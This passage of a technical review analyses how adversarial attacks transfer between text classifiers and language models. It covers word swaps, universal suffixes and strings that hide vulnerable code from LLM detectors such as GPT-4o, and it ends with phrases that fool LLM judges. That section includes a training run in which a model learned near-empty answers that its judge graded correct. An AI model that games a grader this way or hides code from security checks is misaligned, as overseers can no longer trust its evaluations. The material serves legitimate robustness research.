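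The 63-model study is consistent with the same interpretation. Against LSTMs, attacks built on BERT-type models succeeded 35.7% of the time, and attacks built on CNNs succeeded 34.3% of the time. The gap between 36% and 19% therefore seems to exist mainly because BERT-type models are harder to attack, while their advantage as sources of attacks is small at best.

Universal triggers show no clear advantage for either direction. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* built triggers on an LSTM and tried them on BERT, then did the reverse. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

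| Film reviews attacked | Built on the LSTM, tried on BERT | Built on BERT, tried on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13.9 | 41.3 |
| Negative | 51.2 | 25.3 |
| Simple average | 32.6 | 33.3 |

On average, the LSTM and BERT differ by less than a point as sources of attacks that transfer to other models. But the LSTM appears twice as good a source as BERT when only negative reviews are tested, while BERT appears three times as good when only positive reviews are tested.

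The same paper also tested triggers across datasets, using two LSTMs of the same design. Triggers built on a classifier of single sentences lowered the accuracy of a classifier of full film reviews by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. The drops were 34 and 30 points in the other direction. An attacker may therefore not need the target's training data if the task is the same.

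### Attacks built on several models

An attack that fools several models at once has a better chance of fooling another. To build such attacks, Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of a few source models and attacked the average as if it were one classifier. The choice of members matters, and they used a second genetic algorithm to make it. It gives each candidate set $S$ the score

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r(s,t,a)$$

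where $r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from source $s$ to target $t$ under attack method $a$, and $T$ is the pool of models. For each target, the score takes the member whose attacks transfer best, judged by its weaker attack method, and a member never counts as a source for itself.

A set of models can be scored by taking the highest success rate any member achieves on each target and averaging those rates. This favours sets whose members do well on different targets. Suppose model P's attacks fool three targets 45%, 20% and 35% of the time, an average of 33%. Model Q is almost a copy of P, with rates of 46%, 21% and 36%. Model R has rates of 25%, 40% and 30%, a lower average than either. Pairing P with Q scores 34%, because Q has the higher rate on every target. Pairing P with R scores (45 + 40 + 35)/3 = 40%.

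Attacks on these ensembles transferred better than attacks on single models. In some cases they beat the average base rate, meaning they did better than attacks built on a copy of the target. The gains levelled off beyond six members. Ensembles chosen by the algorithm usually did better than ones picked by a senior researcher, especially when the ensembles were small. However, the algorithm had some advantage because it chose members using transfer rates to the same models on which the researchers then tested the attacks.

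The researchers then used a six-model ensemble to build a list of word swaps. They tried every allowed synonym for every word in the training texts and recorded how far each swap lowered the ensemble's logit for the correct class and raised the others. Each swap's score is the average of these effects. An attacker applies the highest-scoring swaps to up to 30% of the words in a new text, without querying the target model. The table compares this list with one based only on how often each word appears in each class of the training data, and with attacks that query the target.

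| Method | Queries per text | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Film reviews, all 63 models | Film reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps scored by six models | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Swaps scored by word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| PWWS on the target | 98 to 176 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic algorithm on the target | 131 to 381 | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

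The word-count list is a useful baseline because it needs no source model. On film reviews its success rate was 79.0%, compared with 87.7% for the six models, so very little of the success there depends on a source model that resembles the target. On news, the six models' success rate was almost 30 points higher than the list's.

The 33% on BERT is well above the 17% to 19% from single source models of other types, but the results aren't directly comparable because an attack using the list keeps swapping words until it reaches the limit, while greedy attacks such as TextFooler stop as soon as the source model's label changes. The ensembles of six also included RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

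The researchers repeated the whole procedure on SNLI to test models that had not been used to choose the swaps. Their list succeeded on 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4% of texts for three such models. TextFooler's success rate was within about 2 percentage points of the list's on each model, using around 24 queries per text. The researchers don't report having human readers check these texts, and some swaps clearly change the meaning. For example, one swap for positive film reviews replaces "average" with the harsher "mediocre".

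### Universal suffixes on small language models

The classifiers above were mostly small networks trained for one task. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) studied language models that classify from a prompt by comparing label words. They searched for a single sequence of 4, 6 or 10 tokens that lowers accuracy on all five tasks when added to the end of the text.

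Their search treats each position in the suffix as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. It uses gradients to adjust the weights and, at the end, keeps the token with the highest weight at each position. It excludes label words such as "yes" so the suffix can't simply state an answer. The published transfer results use Qwen2-1.5B as the source and two models of similar size, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama, as targets. This table gives the accuracy without a suffix and the drop in percentage points with four added tokens, for prompts without solved examples.

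| Task | Qwen2-1.5B (source) | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91%, down 17.2 | 71%, down 28.9 | 45%, down 2.3 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 83%, down 5.5 | 57%, down 14.1 | 57%, down 9.4 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 77%, down 28.1 | 73%, down 45.3 | 73%, down 40.6 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 74%, down 16.4 | 69%, down 0.8 | 49%, down 14.1 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 64%, down 6.3 | 48%, down 0.8 | 55%, down 3.1 |
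| Average drop | 14.7 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

On average, the suffix did more damage to Phi-1.5 than to the model used to build it, which at face value is close to perfect transfer.

On at least two tasks, MRPC and RTE, Phi-1.5 was probably not comparing the sentences even before the attack, and the suffix only changed which answer it favoured by default. All five tasks have two possible answers, and a model that gives every text the same answer can still score well if that answer is the more common one. If it then switches to always giving the other answer, its accuracies before and after must add up to 100%. Phi-1.5's accuracies fit this pattern, falling from 73% to about 27% on MRPC and from 57% to 43% on RTE. The drop on each task was also identical for all three suffix lengths, even though the suffixes were different.

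A model that starts near 50% also has little accuracy to lose. TinyLlama scored slightly below chance on SST-2 before the attack, so its drop of 2.3 points is not evidence of strong resistance.

The sample also seems small. Every drop in the table is a whole multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each figure is based on 128 texts, too few for differences of a few points to mean much.

Adding four solved examples to the prompt increased the average drop on the source model from 14.7 to 24.6 points but reduced it to 7.2 on Phi-1.5 and 12.1 on TinyLlama. So the same kind of attack transfers almost perfectly without the examples and much less well with them. These figures also need some caution, because the drops on SST-2 and BoolQ are identical at every suffix length for both Qwen2 and TinyLlama, which may be a copying error.

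Soor and colleagues didn't test random suffixes, but they ran three older search methods that also produced four-token suffixes on Qwen2. With no solved examples in the prompt, those suffixes each lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy on MRPC by only about 1 point, so not just any four strange tokens would have caused the 45-point drop. But on BoolQ, two of the three older methods hurt TinyLlama more than the new one did, by 18 and 20 points compared with 14. Three suffixes are also too few to show how much damage random ones typically do.

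### From a 14-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o

Some developers use language models to label code as vulnerable or benign before they merge it into a project. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested whether strings optimised on one such classifier work on others. They put the strings in places that shouldn't affect what the program does, such as comments or variable names. They then used a parser and, for a subset, a compiler to check that the code was still valid.

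For each kind of edit, the researchers used gradients from the source model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to search for a string that lowered the margin on ten vulnerable functions. They then applied that string unchanged to every vulnerable function that a target model had detected in a set of 5,000. The targets included versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-5-mini from August 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about models released in 2026.

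| Where the string goes | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 26.9% | 31.1% | 10.6% |
| Comment | 91.5% | 65.5% | 18.3% |
| Switched-off block of code | 98.8% | 71.6% | 28.1% |
| Name of an unused macro | 85.8% | 42.4% | 21.6% |
| Code that never runs | 63.2% | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| At least one of the five works | 99.4% | 87.0% | 44.0% |

The study's best-known figure, 87% for GPT-4o, is the success rate for an attacker who gets five attempts at each function. With one attempt, an attacker would succeed 72% of the time using the best edit and 19% using the worst.

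GPT-4o was also a poor detector before any attack. It flagged 46% of the vulnerable functions and 36% of 500 harmless ones, so its labels carried little information about the code. Many of its correct detections may have had small margins and been easy to flip. GPT-5-mini flagged 74% of the vulnerable functions and 54% of the harmless ones. A classifier that separates spam from ordinary mail with 98% accuracy could respond quite differently to a transferred string.

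Attacks transferred better from larger source models in the one comparison available. Variable names optimised on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fooled Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 6% to 7% of the time. Names optimised on the 14-billion-parameter model fooled it 27% of the time, and names optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself fooled it 93% of the time. A larger source helped much less against GPT-5-mini, where names optimised on the 32-billion-parameter model raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

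Attacks optimised directly on the target model didn't always work best. Comments optimised on the 14-billion-parameter source fooled Llama-3.1-8B 64.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for comments optimised on Llama itself. The search can get stuck, so the success rate of attacks on the model they were optimised on, or on a copy of it, isn't an upper limit on transfer.

The researchers also applied the strings to harmless functions that the models had labelled benign, and every label stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the strings specifically hide vulnerabilities. But a string that makes "benign" more likely after any code would produce the same result. A better test would apply the strings to harmless functions that a model had wrongly flagged as vulnerable. If the model stopped flagging those too, the strings would be shifting its default answer, as the suffix probably did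 with Phi-1.5.

### What random text would have done

Most of these studies compare a target model's performance on attacked text with its performance on clean text. They would also need to test random edits of the same length in the same place to separate the effect of searching for the attack on the source model from the damage that any edit of that size would do.

As a control for one kind of edit, Sun and colleagues placed random tokens in a comment. These fooled the classifier 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for an optimised string of equal length. The comparison presumably used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, since the 91.5% matches the result for that model. Optimising the string clearly made a large difference here, although the source and target models came from the same family. The researchers don't report a random-token figure for GPT-4o.

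The other four edits lacked this control. It would have mattered more for three of them, because the text around the string included words implying that the code was safe, and those words might have swayed a model regardless of the string.

For variable names, the search had much less advantage over random choice. Random names fooled the models 7% to 30% of the time. Names optimised on the 14-billion-parameter source fooled CodeAstra only 4.7% of the time and StarCoder2 only 1.3%. If the range for random names covers all six targets, the search made the attack worse on those two. The 31.1% for GPT-4o is barely above the top of the range.

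None of the older studies tested random edits on the target model. The closest baseline for the 19% transfer rate from LSTMs to BERT-type models comes from Jin and colleagues, who replaced words at random positions in news texts and changed BERT's prediction on about 14% of the texts it had classified correctly. They still chose each synonym by its effect on BERT, so the edits weren't fully random, but the result suggests that a good part of the 19% could come from swapping many words rather than from weaknesses that LSTMs and BERT share. For the natural triggers, nobody has measured how much an ordinary phrase of the same length would lower accuracy. The method excluded sentiment words, but one trigger for positive reviews describes an accident, which could make any text sound more negative.

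Comparing a target model's accuracy on attacks with its overall accuracy on clean text can understate transfer, because attackers usually start from texts that the source model classified correctly, and those tend to be easy. On full film reviews, BERT classified 90.2% of the attacks built on a CNN correctly, only 0.7 points below its 90.9% accuracy on clean reviews. If its accuracy on the original versions of the attacked reviews was, say, 96%, the real drop was almost 6 points. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the target on the original versions of the same texts.

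On SNLI, the same attack lowered BERT's accuracy by 22 to 30 points. Part of that larger drop may come from edits that changed the correct answer, which human checks suggest are more common on SNLI. When an edit changes the correct answer, a good target model will change its label too, and the researcher will count that as a successful transfer. Such edits can therefore inflate transfer rates even more than they inflate success rates on the source model.

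Suppose an attacker alters 400 texts that the source model had classified correctly, causing it to misclassify 200 of them. The target model had classified 360 of the 400 originals correctly, 180 from the 200 that the source now misclassifies and 180 from the other 200. After the attack, the target misclassifies 50 of the first 180 and 6 of the second 180, and it still misclassifies the 40 it originally got wrong. Random edits of the same size would have made the target misclassify 27 of the 360.

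| How the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All errors among attacks that fooled the source | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| Only texts that the target had right before | 50 of 180 | 28% |
| All altered texts that the target had right before | 56 of 360 | 16% |
| The same, minus the effect of random edits | (56 − 27) of 360 | 8 points |

An attacker who tests each text on the source model and sends only the ones that worked should expect a 28% success rate, compared with 16% for one who sends all 400. The 8 points are what the search on the source model added.

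## Why attacks transfer or fail to

With two classes, an attack that fools the source model also fools the target exactly when both models give the attacked text the same label. Good classifiers agree on most ordinary texts because both are usually right, but an attack transfers only if they also agree on a text chosen because the source model gets it wrong.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for when attacks transfer between models. An attack may transfer because the models learned the same fragile patterns, respond to edits in similar ways, or split text into the same tokens. It may fail to transfer because it fits its source model so closely that it works on no other. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Much of the evidence comes from images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, so it may not apply to text.

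### Shared patterns in the data

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict labels, including patterns that no person would notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are useful but fragile. Models trained on similar data probably learn many of the same ones, so an edit that reverses such a pattern can mislead them all.

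Their definition covers two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ turns an input into a number that averages zero over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the most harmful allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature passes the first test and fails the second.

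To find out whether models learn such features, the researchers deliberately mislabelled photos. For example, they might change the pixels in a photo of a dog very slightly, so that a standard classifier called it a cat, and then label it "cat" in a new training set. To a person, every photo in the new set looks wrongly labelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

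| Training photos | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every photo of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing result. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a model that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats, so its accuracy should be below the 10% that guessing achieves on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The model in the bottom row reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from patterns in the tiny pixel changes.

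To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered photos made with one source model. The designs that learned more from those photos were also fooled more often by the source model's attacks. Five designs is a small sample, and a general tendency to pick up fine detail could explain both results. The researchers also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built attacks that don't transfer and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them. This supports the link, but also means that some attacks exploit something other than shared features.

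*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This objection matters less for transfer, which only requires the source and target models to have learned the same patterns for the same task.

For text, the best evidence comes from word counts. Yuan and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label in their training data. In the film reviews they used, "toilet" was associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. They chose word swaps from such counts alone, and the swaps probably worked largely because the target models had learned these associations.

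Models can also share patterns that aren't fragile. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples with their correct labels, teaches the model to rely less on fragile patterns. Yet image experiments suggest that models trained this way can share more attacks, which wouldn't be expected if only fragile patterns caused transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transferred more widely. In one example, an ordinary model relied on feather textures and patches of background, while adversarially trained models tended to focus on general features that many models use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks could transfer poorly between an ordinary and a robust model of the same architecture, but better between robust models of different architectures.

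This suggests that two text classifiers could share a weakness simply because both rely on the word "superb". That hasn't been tested in the same way, since Yuan and colleagues trained all 63 of their classifiers in the ordinary way.

### Aligned gradients and simple source models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a measure of how well an attack should transfer. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the source's and target's loss with respect to the input. The loss rises as a model gets the input more wrong. An attacker who can move the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ does best on the source by moving along $g_s$. For a small move, the target's loss then rises by about

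$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert}$$

An attack built on the target itself would move along $g_t$ and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g_t\rVert$. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the share of the possible damage that transfers:

$$R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Here are three invented targets, with a source gradient of (3, 4) and a distance of 0.2:

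| Target's gradient | Alignment $R$ | Loss added by the transferred attack | Loss added by an attack built on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (40, −20) | 0.18 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

The third target is poorly aligned with the source, but the transferred attack harms it the most because its loss is so sensitive to any change.

Sensitivity may also explain why attacks built on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs more often than the reverse. Alignment can't cause this difference because the cosine is the same in both directions. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, while the other models often focused on a few keywords. Changing those keywords would then have a larger effect on the other models.

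Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the source model. They measure how much the loss at the attacked input varies when the source is retrained on a different sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack probably depends on details specific to one training run.

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten eights and nines. The source and target each learned from a separate set of 5,900 images. For each learning algorithm, the researchers trained a complex version and a simpler one, usually making the latter simpler by penalising large weights more heavily, which gives a smoother function. The simpler versions were better sources on average, even with a fifth of the training data. Alignment also correlated with the share of the damage that transferred. The main findings held for software that detects malicious Android apps, where the attack could only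 add features to an app.

However, some transfer in these experiments had little to do with alignment. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradient, yet attacks built on other models easily fooled them on the digits. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that slightly changes nearly every pixel will probably cross many such thresholds by accident. The forests were much more robust on the Android apps, where the attack changed only a few features. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that large changes to an image can reduce many models' accuracy without revealing any shared weakness.

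Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between versions of the same learning algorithm, so their results do not show that small language models make the best sources. A larger network with strong regularisation can be smoother than a smaller one without it, and in Sun and colleagues' tests on code, the larger source worked better. Sun and colleagues also found that comments optimised on a Qwen model fooled Llama more often than comments optimised on Llama itself. A smoother source may explain this result, because according to Demontis and colleagues, a search on a smoother model can find a better attack.

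The cosine between two models' gradients is hard to use for text because language models usually have different embeddings, and often different tokenizers, so their gradients are taken with respect to different quantities. One could instead make the same few hundred edits to the input text for both models and compare how each edit changes their margins. An attacker without access to the target's scores can't make this comparison in advance.

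### Different tokenizers

The same edit can change the input tokens of two models in quite different ways. With one tokenizer in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), changing only the case of some letters turned a nine-token sentence into one of 13 tokens, and only four of the original tokens remained. A model with another tokenizer would receive different fragments, and one that reads single characters would receive the same number of tokens as before. An attack that works because the source model handles certain fragments badly may fail on a target model that never receives them.

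An attack may not transfer even between models that share a tokenizer, because they can respond differently to the same tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested multilingual models on text split into tokens in unusual ways and found that robustness varied widely between models, languages and tasks. Stronger models were not always more robust.

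The tokenizer was the most important factor in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. The splitting of misspelled words into fragments doesn't explain this well, because their attacks replaced whole words with synonyms and introduced no misspellings. The tokenizer more likely mattered because it affects which patterns a model learns. A word-level model starts with a separate vector for each word, and can learn that "toilet" is bad and "bathroom" is good. A character-level model has to build both words from letters and may learn different associations. If so, the tokenizer mattered partly because it affected which patterns the models shared.

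Sun and colleagues' results are also consistent with a tokenizer effect. Their strings transferred best to a larger model from the source's own family, which probably uses the same tokenizer. But models in a family also share much of their training data and design, so we can't tell which of these caused the better transfer.

### Overfitting to the source model

A search run against only one model can find an edit that exploits a peculiarity of that model, and such an edit may work poorly on other models. If this kind of overfitting is common, changes that make an attack less effective on its source model should sometimes make it more effective on others.

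Gu and colleagues describe a 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads an image during the search, so the attack has to work on many versions of it. Applying these changes more often improved transfer but slightly reduced success on the source model. The random changes seem to keep the search from relying on details that only the source model responds to.

Soor and colleagues' suffixes show a similar trade-off. Adding solved examples to the prompt increased the damage to the source model but reduced it on the other two. However, the examples may also have made those two models harder to fool, so this isn't clear evidence of overfitting.

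An attack can also fail to transfer because the search stopped too early. Suppose the source and target both start with a margin of 2, and each edit lowers the target's margin by 80% as much as the source's. A greedy search that stops when the source's margin reaches −0.1 has lowered it by 2.1, but has lowered the target's by only about 1.7, to 0.3, so the target's label doesn't change. If the search continues until the source's margin is −1, the target's falls to −0.4 and its label flips too. Demontis and colleagues therefore build attacks that the source misclassifies with as much confidence as possible. TextFooler stops at the first flip, so transfer tests that use it may understate what an attacker who kept searching could achieve.

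Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, designed an attack on text classifiers that addresses both problems. It uses several source models and measures their combined confidence as

$$\sum_n w_n\Big(p_n(\text{correct}) - \max_{\text{other}} p_n(\text{other})\Big)$$

where $p_n$ is source model $n$'s probability for a label and $w_n$ is the weight given to that model. The attacker doesn't know which source most resembles the target, so the method tries a varied set of weightings. For each one, it swaps more words than the limit allows, then restores the originals whose return does the least to rebuild the models' confidence.

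Finally, the method picks the candidates that seem most likely to transfer. Liu and colleagues argue that an attack is fragile if it only works at one exact point, because the target model will respond slightly differently from the source models. They look for attacks whose neighbours also lower the source models' confidence.

They report much higher success rates than earlier methods on four datasets and two commercial services, from Alibaba and Google. But they count an attack as successful if any of the selected versions of a text fools the target, so some of the success may come from having several attempts.

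### Models that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues show that two models can share every attack on their input while sharing almost no attacks on their internal vectors. Write a model's margin as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal vector for the text $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. Build a second model by rotating the internal vectors and adjusting the weights to match. With $Q$ as the rotation,

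$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The second model's margin is

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \big(QQ^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

The two rotations cancel, so the models give the same margin for every text. If an attacker changes $x$ to $x'$, then $\tilde f(x') = f(x')$, so any edit that fools one model also fools the other.

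Now suppose that the attacker can add a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vector. The first model's margin changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second model's changes by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

These amounts generally differ. If $\delta$ can have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, the attack that lowers the first model's margin the most is $\delta = -\varepsilon w/\lVert w\rVert$. It lowers that margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$ and the second model's by $\varepsilon\, w\cdot(Qw)/\lVert w\rVert$. Dividing the second by the first gives the transfer ratio:

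$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$, which has the same length. The attack transfers fully only if the rotation leaves $w$ unchanged.

For example, let $w = (2, 1)$ and $\phi(x) = (1, 1)$, which gives a margin of 3. Rotating both vectors 90 degrees clockwise gives a second model with $\tilde w = (1, -2)$ and $\tilde\phi(x) = (1, -1)$, whose margin is also 1 + 2 = 3. Adding $\delta = (-2, -1)$ to the first model's features lowers its margin by 5, to −2, and flips its label. Adding the same $\delta$ to the second model's features changes its margin by −2 + 2 = 0, so it keeps its label.

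A random rotation turns $w$ in a random direction. By the earlier calculation for random directions, the average size of $R$ in $H$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For a vector of 768 numbers, the length used in the standard BERT model, this is 0.029, so the second model typically feels about 3% of the effect. Half the time, the effect even has the wrong sign and makes the second model more confident. Gupta and colleagues also prove that

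$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With 768 dimensions, the chance that even a fifth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in two million.

One experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The researchers took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a model assign them all to another chosen class. When they perturbed the pixels, the attack worked as well or slightly less well on models not used in the search. When they perturbed the vectors inside a layer, the attack still worked on the model used in the search but rarely on the others. Attacks on the first layer they tried transferred somewhat better, perhaps because the models' internal vectors hadn't yet diverged as much.

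Attacks on the internal vectors of language models followed a similar pattern. They mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models but often transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

The first half of the theorem matters more for spam filters and similar systems, because someone who can only submit text to a classifier can't change its internal vectors. But real models don't compute the same function, and a text attack can exploit their differences. Two models that give the same label to 98% of ordinary emails could disagree on most attacked ones, because a search on one model looks for unusual texts that that model gets wrong.

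*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) built attacks on a classifier made of decision trees and tested them on other models. Greedy attacks transferred almost without loss to a second tree-based classifier that agreed with the first on 98% of predictions. Language models agreed with the first classifier far less, at 0.25 to 0.68, and greedy attacks did worse on them than two methods that change several features at once. This suggests that greedy attacks overfit unless the models are nearly the same, but only one pair of models was that similar.

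### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations often predict the same result, so a successful prediction may not show which one is right. For each change below, everything else stays the same.

| Change | Shared patterns | Aligned gradients | Tokenizer | Overfitting | Tested on text classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target has a new tokenizer | Small drop in transfer | Drop if edits now have different effects | Large drop, especially for typos | Drop for closely fitted attacks | Yes, but only with word swaps |
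| Target has new training data | Drop for patterns found only in the old data | Small drop if the source is stable | No change | Drop for closely fitted attacks | Partly, with universal triggers |
| Source model is larger | Rise if it learns more of the target's patterns | Drop if it is less smooth | No change | Drop if it has more peculiarities to exploit | Partly, with mixed results |
| Attack uses several source models | Rise | Rise that levels off | Rise if their tokenizers differ | Rise | Yes, transfer rose |

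Yuan and colleagues tested the first change and found that the size of the drop depended heavily on how the attacker searched. A test with typos would be more informative. If transfer depends on shared patterns, typos that hide important words should still work against a model with a new tokenizer. If it depends on the exact fragments, typos should lose much more of their effect than word swaps do.

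Universal triggers built on one set of film reviews still worked against a classifier trained on another. Either the two sets share some patterns, or the triggers would have harmed any film review classifier. If the tokenizer explanation is right, changing the training data should not reduce transfer, but the test could not check this because it did not include a second target trained on the original data.

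The evidence on whether larger models make better sources is mixed because size affects several things at once. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the number of layers mattered least, but BERT-type models pre-trained on more data were slightly better sources. This fits the shared-pattern explanation, as does the advantage of Sun and colleagues' larger source, though larger models might also have the same tokenizer and a smoother response.

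All four explanations can predict that several source models work better than one. The gradient explanation also predicts that the benefit will level off. Suppose that each model's gradient combines a part that all models share with a private part twice as long, and that the private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other. Averaging $n$ source models keeps the shared part and shrinks the private part by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The alignment with a new target is then

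$$R_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5\,(1 + 4/n)}}$$

This gives 0.20 for one source, 0.35 for six and 0.39 for twelve. The value can never exceed 0.45, because the target has a private part too. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar levelling off beyond six models.

Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from building attacks on up to seven image classifiers instead of one. Their models differed only in their starting weights, and attacks built on one already worked well on the others, so there was little room for improvement. An attacker probably gains more from source models that differ in tokenizer and architecture than from more models of the same design.

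## Experiments on language models used as judges

When a language model grades answers, an attacker manipulates the answer being graded, usually only to improve the verdict. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch intact, but someone attacking a judge may not need to preserve any of the answer's content. A nearly empty answer that gets full marks is a complete success for the attacker.

A judge may give a score, a preference or a decision on whether an answer is correct, and the same attack can look strong when measured on one kind of verdict and weak on another. For example, a phrase that adds half a point to every score might change very few preferences.

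Developers also use judges to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, the judge accepts or rejects them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones. If the judge accepts 40% of the model's real attempts and 67% of copies of a stock phrase, training will favour the phrase, even if nobody set out to attack the judge.

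### Short phrases that raise scores

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, ran an early test of universal triggers on judges. They used 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The judge either scored a text, typically from 1 to 5, or compared it with each of the other candidates in both orders.

For scoring, they took the probability $p(k)$ that the judge gave to each score $k$ and calculated the average:

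$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

A judge that puts 0.6 on a score of 3, 0.3 on 4 and 0.1 on 5 gives the text 3.5.

The researchers built their phrases on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model. A greedy search went through a list of English words, kept the one that raised the judge's rating most on a few dozen texts, and repeated the process for the next word. The table shows the effect of four added words on other texts.

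| What the judge rated | Average score | Average chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 to 4.74 | 50.0% to 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 to 4.35 | 50.0% to 57.1% |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 to 4.63 | 50.0% to 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 to 4.32 | 50.0% to 54.1% |

Adding four words to nearly any text was enough to rank it first when FlanT5 scored texts, but helped only a little when FlanT5 compared them. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can raise a score by exploiting inputs that the model handles badly, while in a comparison it has to work regardless of the other text.

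Comparing texts seems to make FlanT5 harder to fool than scoring them, even when it does both equally well. On the continuity of replies, its scores and comparisons had almost equal correlations with human ratings, at 0.432 and 0.435, but scoring was still much easier to fool. On the overall quality of summaries, the correlations were 0.25 for scores and 0.55 for comparisons, so poor scoring could also explain the difference there. Comparison takes more computation, since ranking 16 summaries requires 240 comparisons but only 16 scores.

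The search drew on a list of English words that included words of praise, so these results don't show whether the phrases worked as meaningless tokens or as compliments.

The researchers also tried to detect the phrases by flagging texts to which another language model assigned a low probability. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of attacks caught, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. For comparison, flagging every text would have scored 0.67, because half the texts in the test contained an attack.

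### Near-empty answers marked as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in their judge when a training run went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared its answers to reference answers. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its responses were the same short phrase, which introduced some reasoning but had none after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the model's responses as correct.

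The researchers then gave ten such inputs to a range of judges. Four contained only punctuation or a blank space, three were short English phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and three were translations of one of those phrases. The questions came from two collections on general subjects and three on mathematics, with the mathematics ranging from primary school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American competition. None of the inputs answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

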